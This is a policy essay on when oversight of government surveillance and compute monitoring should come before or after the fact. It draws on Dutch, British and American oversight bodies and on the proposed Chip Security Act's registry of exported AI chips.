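Lawsuits work better when the plant's owner knows much more about the risks than the regulator does, because a poorly informed regulator may insist on the wrong valve. They can also cost less to run, since courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors have to visit every plant. Safety rules work better when the owner has too little to fear from a court, either because the owner couldn't pay for all the damage or because the victims might never sue, for instance if they can't tell who harmed them.

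Shavell concluded that serious hazards to health and the environment call for substantial direct regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he argued that neither liability nor regulation is always better. Regulators lack perfect information and some offenders escape the courts, so society generally does best by using both.

An agency that monitors companies is like the plant's owner. A judge who must approve its requests is like the safety regulator, and a later reviewer is like the court. The agency knows far more than the judge about its own investigation, which favours late review. But if officials open Merrow's cloud records in secret, Merrow can't complain, which favours prior authorization.

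Late review gives officials a weaker reason to take care than a lawsuit gives a company, unless the reviewer can order them to stop or make amends. A plant owner who loses in court pays for the damage, whereas an official whom PCLOB criticises pays nothing and her agency can carry on as before.

### Patrols and alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided legislative oversight into two kinds in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress routinely checks agencies' work for problems. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and investigates when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer alarms because other people do most of the searching. Alarms also have a political advantage, since they make headlines while routine monitoring is dull work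 that wins few votes, as Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) points out.

Alarms work only if someone notices the problem. Merrow would complain within the hour if the agency cut off its chips, but nobody outside the government and the cloud provider would notice a secret search of Merrow's records. Secret powers therefore need patrols, such as IPCO's inspections of files nobody has complained about.

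Alarms can also mislead if the person raising them has an interest in the outcome. Merrow might accuse the agency of overreach just to delay a justified investigation. Oversight may therefore not make up for what legislators don't know, though Lupia and McCubbins noted in *Learning from Oversight* (1994) that some scholars assumed it would.

### Six tests

Together with the records of the American, British and Australian bodies, these theories suggest six questions to ask about any decision.

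| Question | Check early if | Check late if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | No, or only at great cost | Yes, fairly quickly |
| How many decisions are there? | Few enough to examine each one | So many that an approver would have to skim |
| Are the key facts known in advance? | Yes, and the applicant can document them | No, they emerge while officials use the power |
| How urgent is the decision? | It can wait for days or weeks | A delay of hours would defeat its purpose |
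| Does the affected party know, and can it object? | No | Yes, before an independent body |
| Is the decision individual or general? | It concerns one named person or firm | It sets a rule for many, whose effects take time to appear |

Once a company's research schedule has leaked, no court can make the people who read it forget it. A late check may still prevent the next leak, but it doesn't help the first company.

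The number of decisions matters because an approver with too many to make will rush, and a rushed approver can do more harm than good. Officials may treat her approval as proof that a request was sound and stop checking it themselves. Under Section 702, the number of surveillance targets led Congress to have the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) approve yearly rules for choosing targets instead of approving each target.

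An approver can only check facts that already exist. Murray and colleagues point out that surveillance changes during an operation, as officials revise the "selectors", such as phone numbers, that they use to search bulk data. A judge who approved the original list can't foresee the new one. Murray and colleagues suggest that supervisors spend time inside the agencies and follow live operations.

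Urgency seldom rules out independent approval completely. With Britain's urgent warrants, the surveillance starts on time and a judge can still end it early.

An approver who hears only from officials may never learn of facts they left out, as in the Carter Page case. In *The Secrets of the Secret Court*, Turner notes that one-sided hearings commonly produce lopsided results and proposes an independent ombudsman to keep the FISC within its mandate. Secrecy makes independent approval more valuable, because nobody else will object, but it also makes it harder for the approver to decide correctly.

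An approver has little to test in a general rule, and its faults may appear only after officials have applied it for some time. Companies can challenge a public rule and legislators can debate it, but a secret rule gets no such scrutiny. This strengthens the case for checking a secret rule early, even though the approver will have to judge it in the abstract.

### What a prior check is worth

The answers to these questions often conflict, so it helps to put rough numbers on them. The formula below is a made-up illustration, not a result from the literature. A prior check is worth its cost when

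p × d × H × (1 − q × r) > c

- p is the share of requests that are bad.
- d is the share of bad requests that the prior check catches.
- H is the harm that a bad request does if it goes ahead.
- q is the chance that a later reviewer detects it.
- r is the share of the harm that someone then repairs.
- c is the cost of the check for each request, including the delay.

Suppose 2 per cent of requests to open cloud records are bad, a judge would catch half of those, and each bad request that goes ahead does $100,000 of harm. If nobody looked at the requests again, the judge would prevent an average of p × d × H = 0.02 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $1,000 of harm per request.

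Late review reduces the value of the judge's check because some of the harm can be repaired anyway. If the reviewer detects 30 per cent of bad requests and someone repairs 20 per cent of the harm in those cases, late review recovers 6 per cent of the harm, and the judge's check is worth 0.94, or $940 per request. If both figures are 90 per cent, late review recovers 81 per cent and the judge's check is worth 0.19, or $190. A check that costs $500 per request in staff time and delay would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

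Detecting harm can't make up for being unable to repair it. If the reviewer finds every bad request (q = 1) but nobody can repair any of the harm (r = 0), the judge's check is still worth the full $1,000.

Deterrence is the most important thing the formula omits. Suppose 10 per cent of requests would be bad if no judge read them, but only 2 per cent are bad because officials know a judge will. The judge then prevents eight bad requests in every hundred without seeing them. At the lower rates of detection and repair, that saves another $7,520 per request, eight times as much as her refusals do. Late review also deters officials, so part of that saving might be due to late review rather than the judge.

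The formula also ignores good requests that the judge wrongly refuses, and it treats the early and late checks as independent. In practice, a written application gives a later auditor something to test, which raises q. The judge may also catch only glaring mistakes, which the auditor would have found anyway. Nobody knows p for compute monitoring, and even in the FISC audits, p depends on whether a request counts as bad if it contains any error or only if it contains a material one.

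### The Dutch reform of 2024

Dutch intelligence agencies argued that they couldn't know the key facts of a cyber operation in advance, and in 2024 new rules from parliament moved part of the agencies' oversight to a later stage. The intelligence act of 2017 had set up a strict early check. A minister approves the use of an intrusive power, such as hacking or tapping, and an independent committee, the TIB, then reviews that permission, according to the TIB's annual report for 2025. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, it lapses. A second committee, the CTIVD, supervises how the agencies use their powers, but under the 2017 act its supervisors couldn't order them to stop an operation.

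The agencies complained that the 2017 act hindered fast, flexible cyber operations, according to a TIB letter to parliament (2025). Suppose an agency wants to break into a server that Russian hackers have taken over. Until its technicians are inside, they may not know what software the server runs or how easily they could crash it. The hackers may also move to another server overnight, and the agency would lose them if it had to make a new request and wait for the TIB.

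A temporary act in force since 1 July 2024 relaxed the rules for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, chiefly Russia and China. The TIB still approves the hacking or interception itself. The CTIVD took over supervision of technical risks during hacking, and of new phone numbers, devices or accounts that the agencies add to a running operation. It also supervises automated analysis of metadata from bulk interception, such as who contacted whom. If it finds that an agency has broken the law, it can order the agency to stop using the power or to delete what it collected. In *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (2025), a letter to the lower house of parliament, the responsible ministers explained that they wanted supervision to suit the stage an operation has reached and the speed at which it changes.

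The act tightened control in one area: because of rulings by the EU Court of Justice, the agencies now need the TIB's approval to intercept traffic and location data in real time. Ministers can also now appeal either committee's binding decisions to the country's highest administrative court. Previously, a dispute with the TIB over what the law meant could block an operation, and there was no way to settle it. A committee that evaluated the 2017 act had called this a design flaw.

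The six tests support much of this reform. New servers turn up often and at short notice, so prior approval of each one would be slow and might add little. The case for reviewing technical risks only after the fact is weaker. Hackers often route attacks through machines that belong to unsuspecting companies, and if an agency crashes one of them, deleting the data it collected won't restore the machine. The owner may also never learn who caused the crash.

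Mistakes in sharing data abroad are even harder to correct. The act lets the agencies give foreign services raw data from the exploratory phase of bulk interception five days after the CTIVD learns of the minister's permission. The CTIVD can only advise the minister. In a letter to parliament, the CTIVD (2025) called its lack of binding power illogical and pointed out that it can't investigate what happens to the data in other countries.

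Ministers rejected the proposal in *Beantwoording inzake Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2026), their answers to questions from the lower house. They said that the agencies sometimes need foreign help to make technical sense of the data, and that a binding check could restrict them unnecessarily. But the agencies already have to wait five days, so a binding decision within that time would delay them only if the CTIVD objected.

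### What the Dutch evaluations found

The reform has produced little evidence so far, because the CTIVD wasn't ready for its new tasks. The government had promised it ten extra staff in 2022, but it had no room for them until it moved into a second office in April 2025. It began full supervision on 1 October 2025, fifteen months after the act took effect. The TIB had refused to assess requests under the new act unless the CTIVD could supervise the resulting operations, so the agencies hardly used several of the new rules. They submitted one trial request under the rule on technical risks and three under the rule on adding new phone numbers and devices.

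The TIB's condition prevented a gap in oversight. If the TIB had given up its early check before the CTIVD could carry out the later one, q in the formula would have been close to zero for those decisions.

The automated analysis had not begun by April 2026, because the agencies and the two committees disagreed about which activities the law covers. *Beantwoording vragen invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2026), the ministers' answers to the Senate, sets out the dispute. The committees think the safeguards apply at every stage before the data can enter an investigation, while the agencies think the safeguards apply only when analysts use the metadata to identify people or organisations. The CTIVD also reported arguments about how precisely a hacking request must describe the technical risks. Parliament could postpone the check, but it still needed to define beforehand what the committees would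 check.

Ministers nonetheless expect the act to work well, based on interviews inside the two agencies, which reported a better view of hostile states. The agencies must report their results whenever they ask to renew an operation, but the TIB saw no significant extra results from hacking under the new act. Neither account is conclusive, because the agencies had wanted the act and the TIB had seen renewals for only some operations. Both the ministers and the TIB accept that it is too early to judge the act fully.

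The reform also slowed some early checks. A few TIB decisions took more than four weeks. The TIB says its decisions have become much longer because the appeal court may need to see every point that influenced them. By December 2025 ministers had appealed only once. In another case the TIB prepared for an appeal that ministers never filed, which strained its staff and delayed the decision. It urged the agencies to renew the affected operations under the 2017 act to avoid interrupting them.

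Ministers now favour a legal deadline for the TIB, but the TIB sees drawbacks. MPs from the left-wing party GroenLinks-PvdA asked how a committee under time pressure could avoid poorly reasoned decisions.

The CTIVD has never used its power to give binding orders. It reports that milder steps were enough and that the agencies took them more seriously because an order might follow. This is some evidence of the deterrent effect that the formula leaves out. But the CTIVD was assessing its own power, and at the time it had been supervising the full range of operations for only two months.

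The history of a promise about streaming best supports the agencies' argument about facts that emerge late. During the debate over the 2017 act, a minister promised that the agencies would discard traffic from services such as Netflix, Spotify and BitTorrent before examining it, on the assumption that it was of no use to them. Ministers now say that experience has disproved this, because a foreign hacker can hide an attack in download or streaming traffic. The promise doesn't apply to investigations under the temporary act, and ministers want to drop it for all others, which neither committee opposes.

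Both committees want a future law to merge them because their work on the same operations increasingly overlaps. Ministers are already preparing that law and have promised to keep evaluating the temporary act until it expires on 1 July 2028.

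## Who should decide whether a chip registry may exist?

Before a government can open a chip registry, someone has to decide which chips count, which owners must report them, what each entry contains, who may read it and how long the government keeps it. These choices limit the harm that a leak or a prying official can do later.

The details of a registry make a large difference to Merrow. A registry limited to owners of 1,000 chips or more would leave out Merrow, which has 500. An entry with Merrow's name, its town and a chip count would reveal little more than a trade directory does. An entry with the building and purchase date of every chip would show rivals how fast Merrow is expanding and thieves where to find the chips. Merrow also has more to fear if tax inspectors, the police and friendly foreign governments can all read its entry than if only five export-control officers can. If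 the government never deletes old entries, together they will show the history of the company's growth.

### What the Chip Security Act would allow

The nearest American equivalent is the Chip Security Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department keep such a record for chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls, approved it on 26 March 2026 to stop smugglers from supplying foreign adversaries, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

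The bill would mainly require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip sent abroad, so that officials can check whether anyone has diverted it to a barred destination. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), required location verification for every chip within 180 days. The committee's version allows a year and lets the department choose among methods. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) mentions on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers.

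The committee's version also lets the department keep a record of the location and end-user of every exported advanced chip (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The bill's sponsor set out this power in a revised text that he offered in June as an amendment to the House defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Under that text, officials could verify a chip's owner and location by any method the Commerce Secretary thought appropriate. They could also demand information for this record from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes exported chips. The table compares the June text with the five choices.

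| Choice | The June 2026 text |
| --- | --- |
| Which chips? | Exported AI chips for data centres, and computers that contain them, but not ordinary processors or network switches |
| Which owners? | Anyone who holds these chips abroad, with no duty to cover chips inside the United States |
| Which details? | Location and current end-user, plus other information that officials need to maintain the record |
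| Who may look? | No list of permitted readers or purposes |
| How long? | No limit on keeping data and no expiry date |

The June text doesn't require a court's approval or an independent review of the record. It applies two sections of the 2018 export-control law. One restricts public release of information that companies hand over, and the other exempts the department's decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Many of the companies in the record would be foreign, so they would have no vote in American elections either.

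The department must consult the public and privacy experts about the security mechanisms, and from the second year it must report to Congress on how to improve them, but neither duty covers the record. The Congressional Budget Office expected the department to need ten more employees to write rules and reports, process licences and look for unlicensed exporters, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

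Because the record is optional, the Commerce Secretary could start it years later without another vote in Congress. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants Congress to make it compulsory, partly because complete records could help verify a future treaty on AI. That is a reasonable argument for a registry, and making the registry compulsory would at least force Congress to decide openly that it should exist. But it would also make the blanks in the last two rows of the table more serious.

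Congress seems likely to pass some version of the Act. The Senate's defence bill already included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the Act had changed only minimally. By 4 December neither chamber had voted on the final bill and congressional leaders had not released its text, so it is unclear whether the power to keep a record survived.

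### The American telephone-records programme

The FISC once approved a far larger pool of records. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush had the National Security Agency (NSA) collect Americans' call records on his own authority. In May 2006 his administration asked the court to authorize the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation.

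The court ordered certain phone companies to hand over the records of nearly all their customers' calls, every day. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said. The government had to ask the court to renew the order about every 90 days. By January 2014, fifteen judges had approved the programme 36 times.

The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because investigators couldn't find hidden links between terrorists without it. The NSA kept the records for five years. Analysts could start a search only from a phone number that the agency reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism, but the search could then follow calls outward through three steps. PCLOB later gave an example in which each person has 75 contacts, so the third step alone reaches 75 × 75 × 75 numbers, or about 420,000.

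In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been breaking the rule on searches. The agency had automatically compared each day's new records with a list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this part of the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively". For about six months the court required the NSA to get its permission for each search, except in emergencies. The court could act firmly once the government disclosed the facts, but by then it had been approving the programme for more than two years.

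The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order addressed to part of the phone company Verizon. After the leak, FISC judge Claire Eagan wrote the court's first full explanation of why Section 215 allowed bulk collection. The court published it that September, seven years after it first approved the programme. Eagan noted that no phone company had ever challenged an order.

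PCLOB reported in January 2014. By three votes to two, its members found that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and they called for it to end. The majority gave four main reasons:

- The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the government collected them.
- If every call record is relevant, the word "relevant" no longer limits anything.
- The statute didn't let the court order companies to supply new records every day as they created them.
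- The statute let the FBI obtain records, but these went to the NSA.

The majority also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In one case the programme had arguably helped identify a previously unknown terrorism suspect, who had not been planning an attack.

The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable. Brand added that PCLOB should leave the legal question to the courts, which were already considering it. Her objection was fair, since many judges had accepted the government's reading and the board had no power to settle what a statute means. But all five members agreed on some immediate limits, such as keeping the records for three years instead of five.

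In May 2015 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court in New York unanimously reached the same legal conclusion as PCLOB's majority, that Congress had not authorised bulk collection. The judges reasoned that the government's idea of relevance would also let it collect everyone's financial or medical records. They didn't order an immediate stop, since Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June and Congress was already debating what should replace it. The law lapsed, and a day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection from the end of November. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the government needed a FISC order based on a specific term, such as a phone number, to obtain them.

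### Was secrecy to blame?

Early approval failed partly because the judges worked in secret and heard only the government. The appeals case began with the leak, which let the campaigners who brought it, as Verizon customers, point to an order that covered their calls. An opposing lawyer would also have been more useful here than in the Carter Page case, because the main dispute was over the meaning of a statute, and a lawyer could have argued about that without seeing the FBI's files.

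The later cases show that an opponent might not have been enough. In December 2013 a district judge in New York heard both sides in public and upheld the programme, the decision that the appeals court later reversed. In June 2015 the government asked the FISC to let collection resume until the ban took effect. Judge Michael Mosman read arguments from opponents of the programme, disagreed with the appeals court and approved the request. Congress's delay of the ban to allow for a transition gave him another reason to approve it, but he also continued to defend the FISC's old reading of Section 215.

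Secrecy also made it harder for other judges to challenge a doubtful reading of the law. The FISC's first order in 2006 didn't explain why every call record was relevant, so later judges inherited a result without a full argument for it, and customers couldn't appeal. If the court had published its reasoning in 2006 without naming the companies, another court or Congress could have corrected the reading years earlier.

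After-the-fact review did not work much better before the leak. PCLOB had no full-time chair until May 2013, the month before Snowden's disclosures. Section 215 also had an expiry date, but Congress extended it in 2010 and again in 2011 while most of the public knew nothing of the programme. The government had prepared classified briefing papers for members of Congress, but in 2011 the House intelligence committee didn't share them with the rest of the House, so many members voted to renew a power without knowing its main use.

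The 2015 expiry date had a very different effect. By then, members of Congress had PCLOB's report and the appeals court's ruling, and anyone who wanted to keep the power had to find a majority for a new law. An expiry date can force lawmakers to decide, but they need an honest account of what they are renewing.

### British warrants for bulk datasets

Britain also asks judges to approve pools of data, but it asks them more precise questions. A bulk personal dataset, such as a list of airline passengers, holds information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence agencies. The government did not publicly acknowledge that the agencies used such datasets until March 2015. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal later ruled that their use had breached the right to privacy until then.

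Since the 2016 Act, an agency has needed a warrant under the double lock to keep and search such a dataset. A class warrant covers datasets of one type, such as travel records. The agency needs a specific warrant for a dataset that includes health records or raises new or contentious issues. For both kinds of warrant, the minister must also be satisfied with the arrangements for storing the data and protecting it from unauthorised disclosure.

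In 2024 Parliament added a lighter system for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as published news articles. The head of an agency defines a category, and a commissioner decides whether datasets in that category meet that description. For the next year, officials can add datasets in the category without asking a commissioner about each one. They normally need a commissioner's approval for each dataset outside an approved category. The government wanted this change because agencies had needed the same double lock even for public material that a university could download freely.

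A judge can easily review a category if its limits are clear. "Published company registers" would be clear enough, but "commercial information about AI" could cover both a press release and Merrow's cloud invoices. If a commissioner approved the second description, officials would decide almost everything that mattered. The FISC had a similar problem with the word "relevant".

British commissioners show that a judge can usefully review a data collection even when there is no suspect. She can ask why an agency needs dates of birth, or why it must keep records for five years. Her approval matters mainly because people don't know which datasets the agencies hold. But chip owners know when an ordinary registry covers them, and they can object before the law creating it passes.

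### A statute, a judge or an expiry date

Those who want a judge to approve a chip registry can argue that a government can't take back data once it has been pooled. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check files on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Better security afterwards couldn't undo the theft. A registry that listed the location of every large group of AI chips would attract spies and saboteurs as well as thieves. Even deleting the data can take years. When the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records ended in 2015, the agency stopped analysts from using the old records but had to keep them while lawsuits continued.

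A judge, though, would have no individual facts to examine, because a registry treats Merrow like every other owner. She would have to weigh national security against the commercial risks to thousands of companies. Legislators are better placed to make that choice, and voters can remove them for making it badly. On the six tests, the danger of an irreversible leak favours an early check, but the rule's generality favours a later one.

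A public statute can provide much of the early check on a chip registry. Legislatures already create reporting duties this way. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that President Trump signed a law on energy projects on 3 December. One provision requires data centres to report their energy use to a federal statistics agency, according to Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*. Members of Congress debated the bill in public, and opponents could argue against it before it took effect.

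But a statute is an effective check only if legislators make the five choices themselves. If they write only that a department "may maintain a record", they leave officials to decide who reads it and when to delete it. A clause limiting readers to named export-control staff would protect Merrow more than a judge's approval of an open-ended power would. Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Chip Security Act, described its aim as being able to tell which country a chip goes to. Inspectors also need the building's address, but few other officials do.

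Legislators should also see a privacy assessment before they vote, or at least before the registry opens. It would explain why officials need each detail, who could misuse it and how the agency would respond to a leak. A 2002 law already requires US agencies to assess many new systems that hold personal information, but it doesn't cover purely commercial secrets, which are most of what Merrow has to lose. An agency that writes its own assessment will be tempted to play down the risks. An independent body could publish comments on the assessment and have the power to keep the registry closed until it passes a security test. A binding early check works well for the narrow question of security, because engineers can test a database before it holds real entries.

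Instead of creating a central registry, legislators could have chipmakers and cloud providers keep the records and answer specific requests, as phone companies have done since 2015. No single theft could then expose all the records. But a seller may not want to discover that its customers are smuggling chips, and it may lose track of chips after a resale. A government that needs to know how many chips are in a country would probably still want its own list.

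Whether the registry is worth its risks will become clear only with use. An expiry date after about five years would make legislators return to that question. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, the department's yearly reports on security mechanisms would end about five years after enactment, so Congress could have the registry expire on the same date. At least six months before the registry expires, a reviewer should report on how many diverted chips it has helped to find, who has read it and what has leaked. The reviewer would have to come from outside the department, because officials who run a registry have an interest in keeping it.

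An expiry date could let a useful registry lapse because legislators are quarrelling about something else, but that would do less damage than a gap in surveillance. Companies usually leave AI chips in the same data centre for years, so a list that is three months out of date is still mostly right, whereas officials can't go back and listen to a call they missed. The law should also state what happens to the data on the expiry date. Otherwise the duty to report would end while officials kept searching the old entries, much as Section 702 collection continued after its law had lapsed. Officials could instead seal the entries for a few months while legislators debate renewal, then delete them if the law isn't renewed.

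All this assumes that the government announces the registry. An intelligence agency could instead build one in secret from customs records and shipping lists. Merrow couldn't object to that, and most legislators might not know what they were renewing. In that case, the agency should need an independent judge's approval before it collects the data. The judge should first hear from a lawyer who opposes the collection, and she should publish her reading of the law even if the list stays secret.

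## Who should approve access to chip and cloud records?

A law that creates a chip registry must also specify who may access it. Officials can learn Merrow's secrets by demanding records from Merrow or its cloud provider, searching records the government already holds, or getting records from another agency. Merrow's exposure may be the same in all three cases, but only a demand involves someone outside government who could object.

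### What BIS can demand

Under the 2018 export-control law, BIS can require companies subject to the law to produce their records and can inspect their books. If a company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena. A judge becomes involved only if the company defies the subpoena and the government asks a court to enforce it. BIS agents generally need a warrant to search an office in a criminal case, and they rely on the host government's cooperation to check chips abroad.

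BIS also obtains records by attaching conditions to export licences. A January 2026 rule on chips for China requires the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users, according to the text in the Federal Register. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that exporters must also give BIS lists of the intended remote users. Under its November 2026 rule, BIS also expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres run on their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

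BIS's authority over cloud providers is less certain. WilmerHale points out that the November rule appears to expand that authority beyond chip exports to the rental of computing power, and that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a bill on the subject. A provider might therefore resist a demand for its records by arguing that BIS has no authority over such rentals.

No independent body has to approve any of these demands beforehand. Once BIS has the records, its staff can search them without asking anyone outside the agency. The 2018 law also requires departments to exchange information relevant to export enforcement.

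### Independent approval of British police requests

British police need independent approval for most requests for communications data, which is information about a call or message but not its contents. Until 2019, a senior officer in the same force usually approved these requests. A new office of civil servants then took over the decisions, and it merged with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) in March 2024.

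Suppose a detective wants to know who phoned a robbery suspect last Tuesday. She writes a request giving the number, the dates, the crime and her reasons. A specialist in her force checks it and sends it to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), where an official decides whether it is necessary and proportionate.

In 2024 IPCO received 329,098 of these applications, 45 per cent more than its predecessor received in 2020. It made 320,539 decisions, an average of nearly 880 a day. It authorised 291,345 applications, returned 29,129 for more work and rejected 65.

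IPCO's rejection rate of 0.02 per cent understates how often it objected, because it also sent back about 9 per cent of the applications it decided. Some had only clerical faults, such as a wrong date, but its officials cited a failure to show necessity 8,320 times and a failure to show proportionality 5,710 times. Returning an application protects people only if the police then narrow it or drop it, and the figures don't separate those cases from ones in which the police just gave a better explanation.

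IPCO aims to decide urgent applications within six working hours, less urgent ones by the end of the next working day and routine ones by the sixth working day. These are targets, not measured times. Police have an incentive to label applications urgent, and the urgent share more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25 per cent. The increase delayed routine applications, and inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the urgent label. After IPCO raised the problem with them, the share fell to 18 per cent by November.

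British law also distinguishes between two kinds of communications data. Entity data identifies a person or device, such as the holder of a phone number. Events data describes what someone did at a particular time, such as making a call. Police can generally request entity data for any crime, but events data only for serious crimes. If compute records were divided the same way, the name on Merrow's cloud account would be entity data, and the hours when its chips were running would be events data.

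The British system has a large national security exception that lets the intelligence agencies get communications data without IPCO's approval. A government that treated all compute monitoring as national security work could avoid the independent check in the same way.

Agencies can also avoid the approval system by asking a company to hand over data voluntarily. In 2023 IPCO's inspectors found that MI5 had arrangements for this, and GCHQ interpreted the rules the same way. The Commissioner concluded that both had wrongly disregarded a code of practice under which they should not invite voluntary disclosure. But he accepted that strict compliance would be unworkable, because an agency often can't know in advance whether a company holds the data as a telecoms operator. The government removed the provision from the code in June 2025. A cloud provider that wants government contracts may be just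 as willing to help, so an approval rule for compute records should cover requests for voluntary disclosure as well as orders.

### National security letters

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand some records without outside approval. A senior FBI official can sign one for phone, bank or credit records that are relevant to a national security investigation. The FBI can't use the letter to get the contents of messages, and the letter often forbids the company to tell the customer. Congress loosened the rules in 2001, and the number of requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 56,000 in 2004.

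In March 2007 Glenn Fine, then the Justice Department's inspector general, published the first detailed audit. His staff read 77 investigation files from four field offices, which contained 293 letters, and found 22 possible violations that the FBI had not reported, equal to 7.5 per cent of the letters. In some cases the company had sent more than the FBI asked for. The FBI had reported only 26 possible violations from the whole country over three years. Fine's sample was small, but the FBI then reviewed a tenth of its national security investigations and found a slightly higher rate, about 9 per cent.

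Fine also found that an FBI counterterrorism unit had sent more than 700 "exigent letters" to three phone companies. The letters claimed emergencies, many of which didn't exist, and often promised that a subpoena would follow. In a later report, Fine described how phone company employees had worked inside the FBI's offices and answered requests that agents made by email, phone and sticky note. Even if the law had required approval for formal letters, an approver would never have seen those requests.

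The FBI banned exigent letters in 2007 and required one of its lawyers to review every national security letter. It also introduced software to create and count national security letters, because its old database had missed many of them. The Justice Department began auditing FBI field offices. In 2015, Congress banned using the letters for bulk collection. None of these reforms required a judge to approve the letters.

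An expert group appointed by President Barack Obama had recommended in 2013 that a judge approve the letters except in emergencies. James Comey, then the FBI director, objected that this would make records harder to get in a terrorism case than in a bank fraud case, where prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena without a judge's prior approval. He was right about the inconsistency, but a person whose bank records the FBI obtains in a fraud case may learn of it at trial, and many intelligence investigations never lead to a trial.

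From 2023 to 2025 the FBI issued roughly 9,000 to 11,000 national security letters a year, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office decides about thirty times as many applications, so the number of letters is a weak reason for leaving all the approvals to the FBI.

### Counting FBI searches for Americans

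Officials can search data the government already has without sending anyone a demand. The best-documented case is the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans, although the published figures are easy to misread.

The FBI originally counted every search, so ten searches for the same email address counted as ten. Starting with its 2022 figures, it counted each search term once, however often staff used it. It also recalculated its 2021 total.

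| Twelve months to November | Every search counted | Each term counted once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | About 3.4 million | About 3 million |
| 2022 | About 204,000 | About 119,000 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

The change in method explains little of the fall, because both counts dropped by more than 90 per cent between 2021 and 2022. The 2021 total was also unusually high because it included about 1.9 million terms connected with possible victims of foreign hackers attacking critical infrastructure. Associated Press' *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025) reported the later fall to 5,518 in 2024 and named repeated improper or unjustified searches as a key source of concern about the law.

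One American can account for several of the 7,413 terms in 2025, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. If a batch of fifty terms includes one American, the FBI counts all fifty. But the count leaves out repeated searches for the same term, and the FISC's March 2026 ruling cast doubt on whether agencies had logged all the filtered searches. ODNI reports that the FBI receives data on only about 3 per cent of Section 702 targets, so its staff search a small part of the collection.

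In the letter to Congress that The Record published, the FBI did not explain the increase from 2024. It estimates that 3,934 of the terms in 2025 related to people it was investigating and that it used 786 mainly to protect the person concerned, for example from hackers.

### Should a judge approve each search?

In September 2023 three of PCLOB's five members recommended that each search for an American require the FISC's approval. The government had collected these Americans' messages without a warrant, and the majority wanted a neutral decision-maker to review each search before officials read the messages. The majority also complained that the government had offered little evidence that nearly five million FBI searches between 2019 and 2022 were valuable. For intelligence searches, the judge would apply the agencies' existing test, that a search be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.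 Searches for evidence of a crime would require probable cause. The majority allowed exceptions for emergencies and for people who consented.

The dissenters, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, argued that the government had already collected the messages lawfully and that court approval would seriously damage the programme. They preferred stricter controls inside the FBI. The security agencies also opposed the recommendation. Matt Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, told Congress in 2023 that getting a court order "can take weeks" (Joel, 2026, *A Hybrid Role for the Court in U.S. Person Queries*). He added that officials often search early in an investigation, when they don't know enough to show probable cause. In April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie.

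Joel, a former civil liberties officer for the Director of National Intelligence, proposes that the FISC approve only "sensitive" searches in advance. That category already includes searches for politicians and journalists, and he would add people taking part in protests and other activity that the First Amendment protects. The court would check the remaining searches afterwards. If it found serious and persistent violations, it could temporarily require advance approval for more kinds of search.

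Britain has a similar arrangement on a very small scale. Since 2024, analysts have needed a judicial commissioner's approval before searching bulk intercepts for confidential journalistic material. Commissioners gave eight such approvals in 2024, and another 15 for searching material from bulk hacking.

### Would court approval be too slow?

Olsen's estimate of weeks makes sense for the applications the FISC usually receives. The first application to monitor Carter Page, for example, was more than 80 pages long. But a search for an American already requires a short written justification and approval from an FBI supervisor or lawyer. If Congress kept the existing test, the FBI could send that justification to the court instead of writing a long application.

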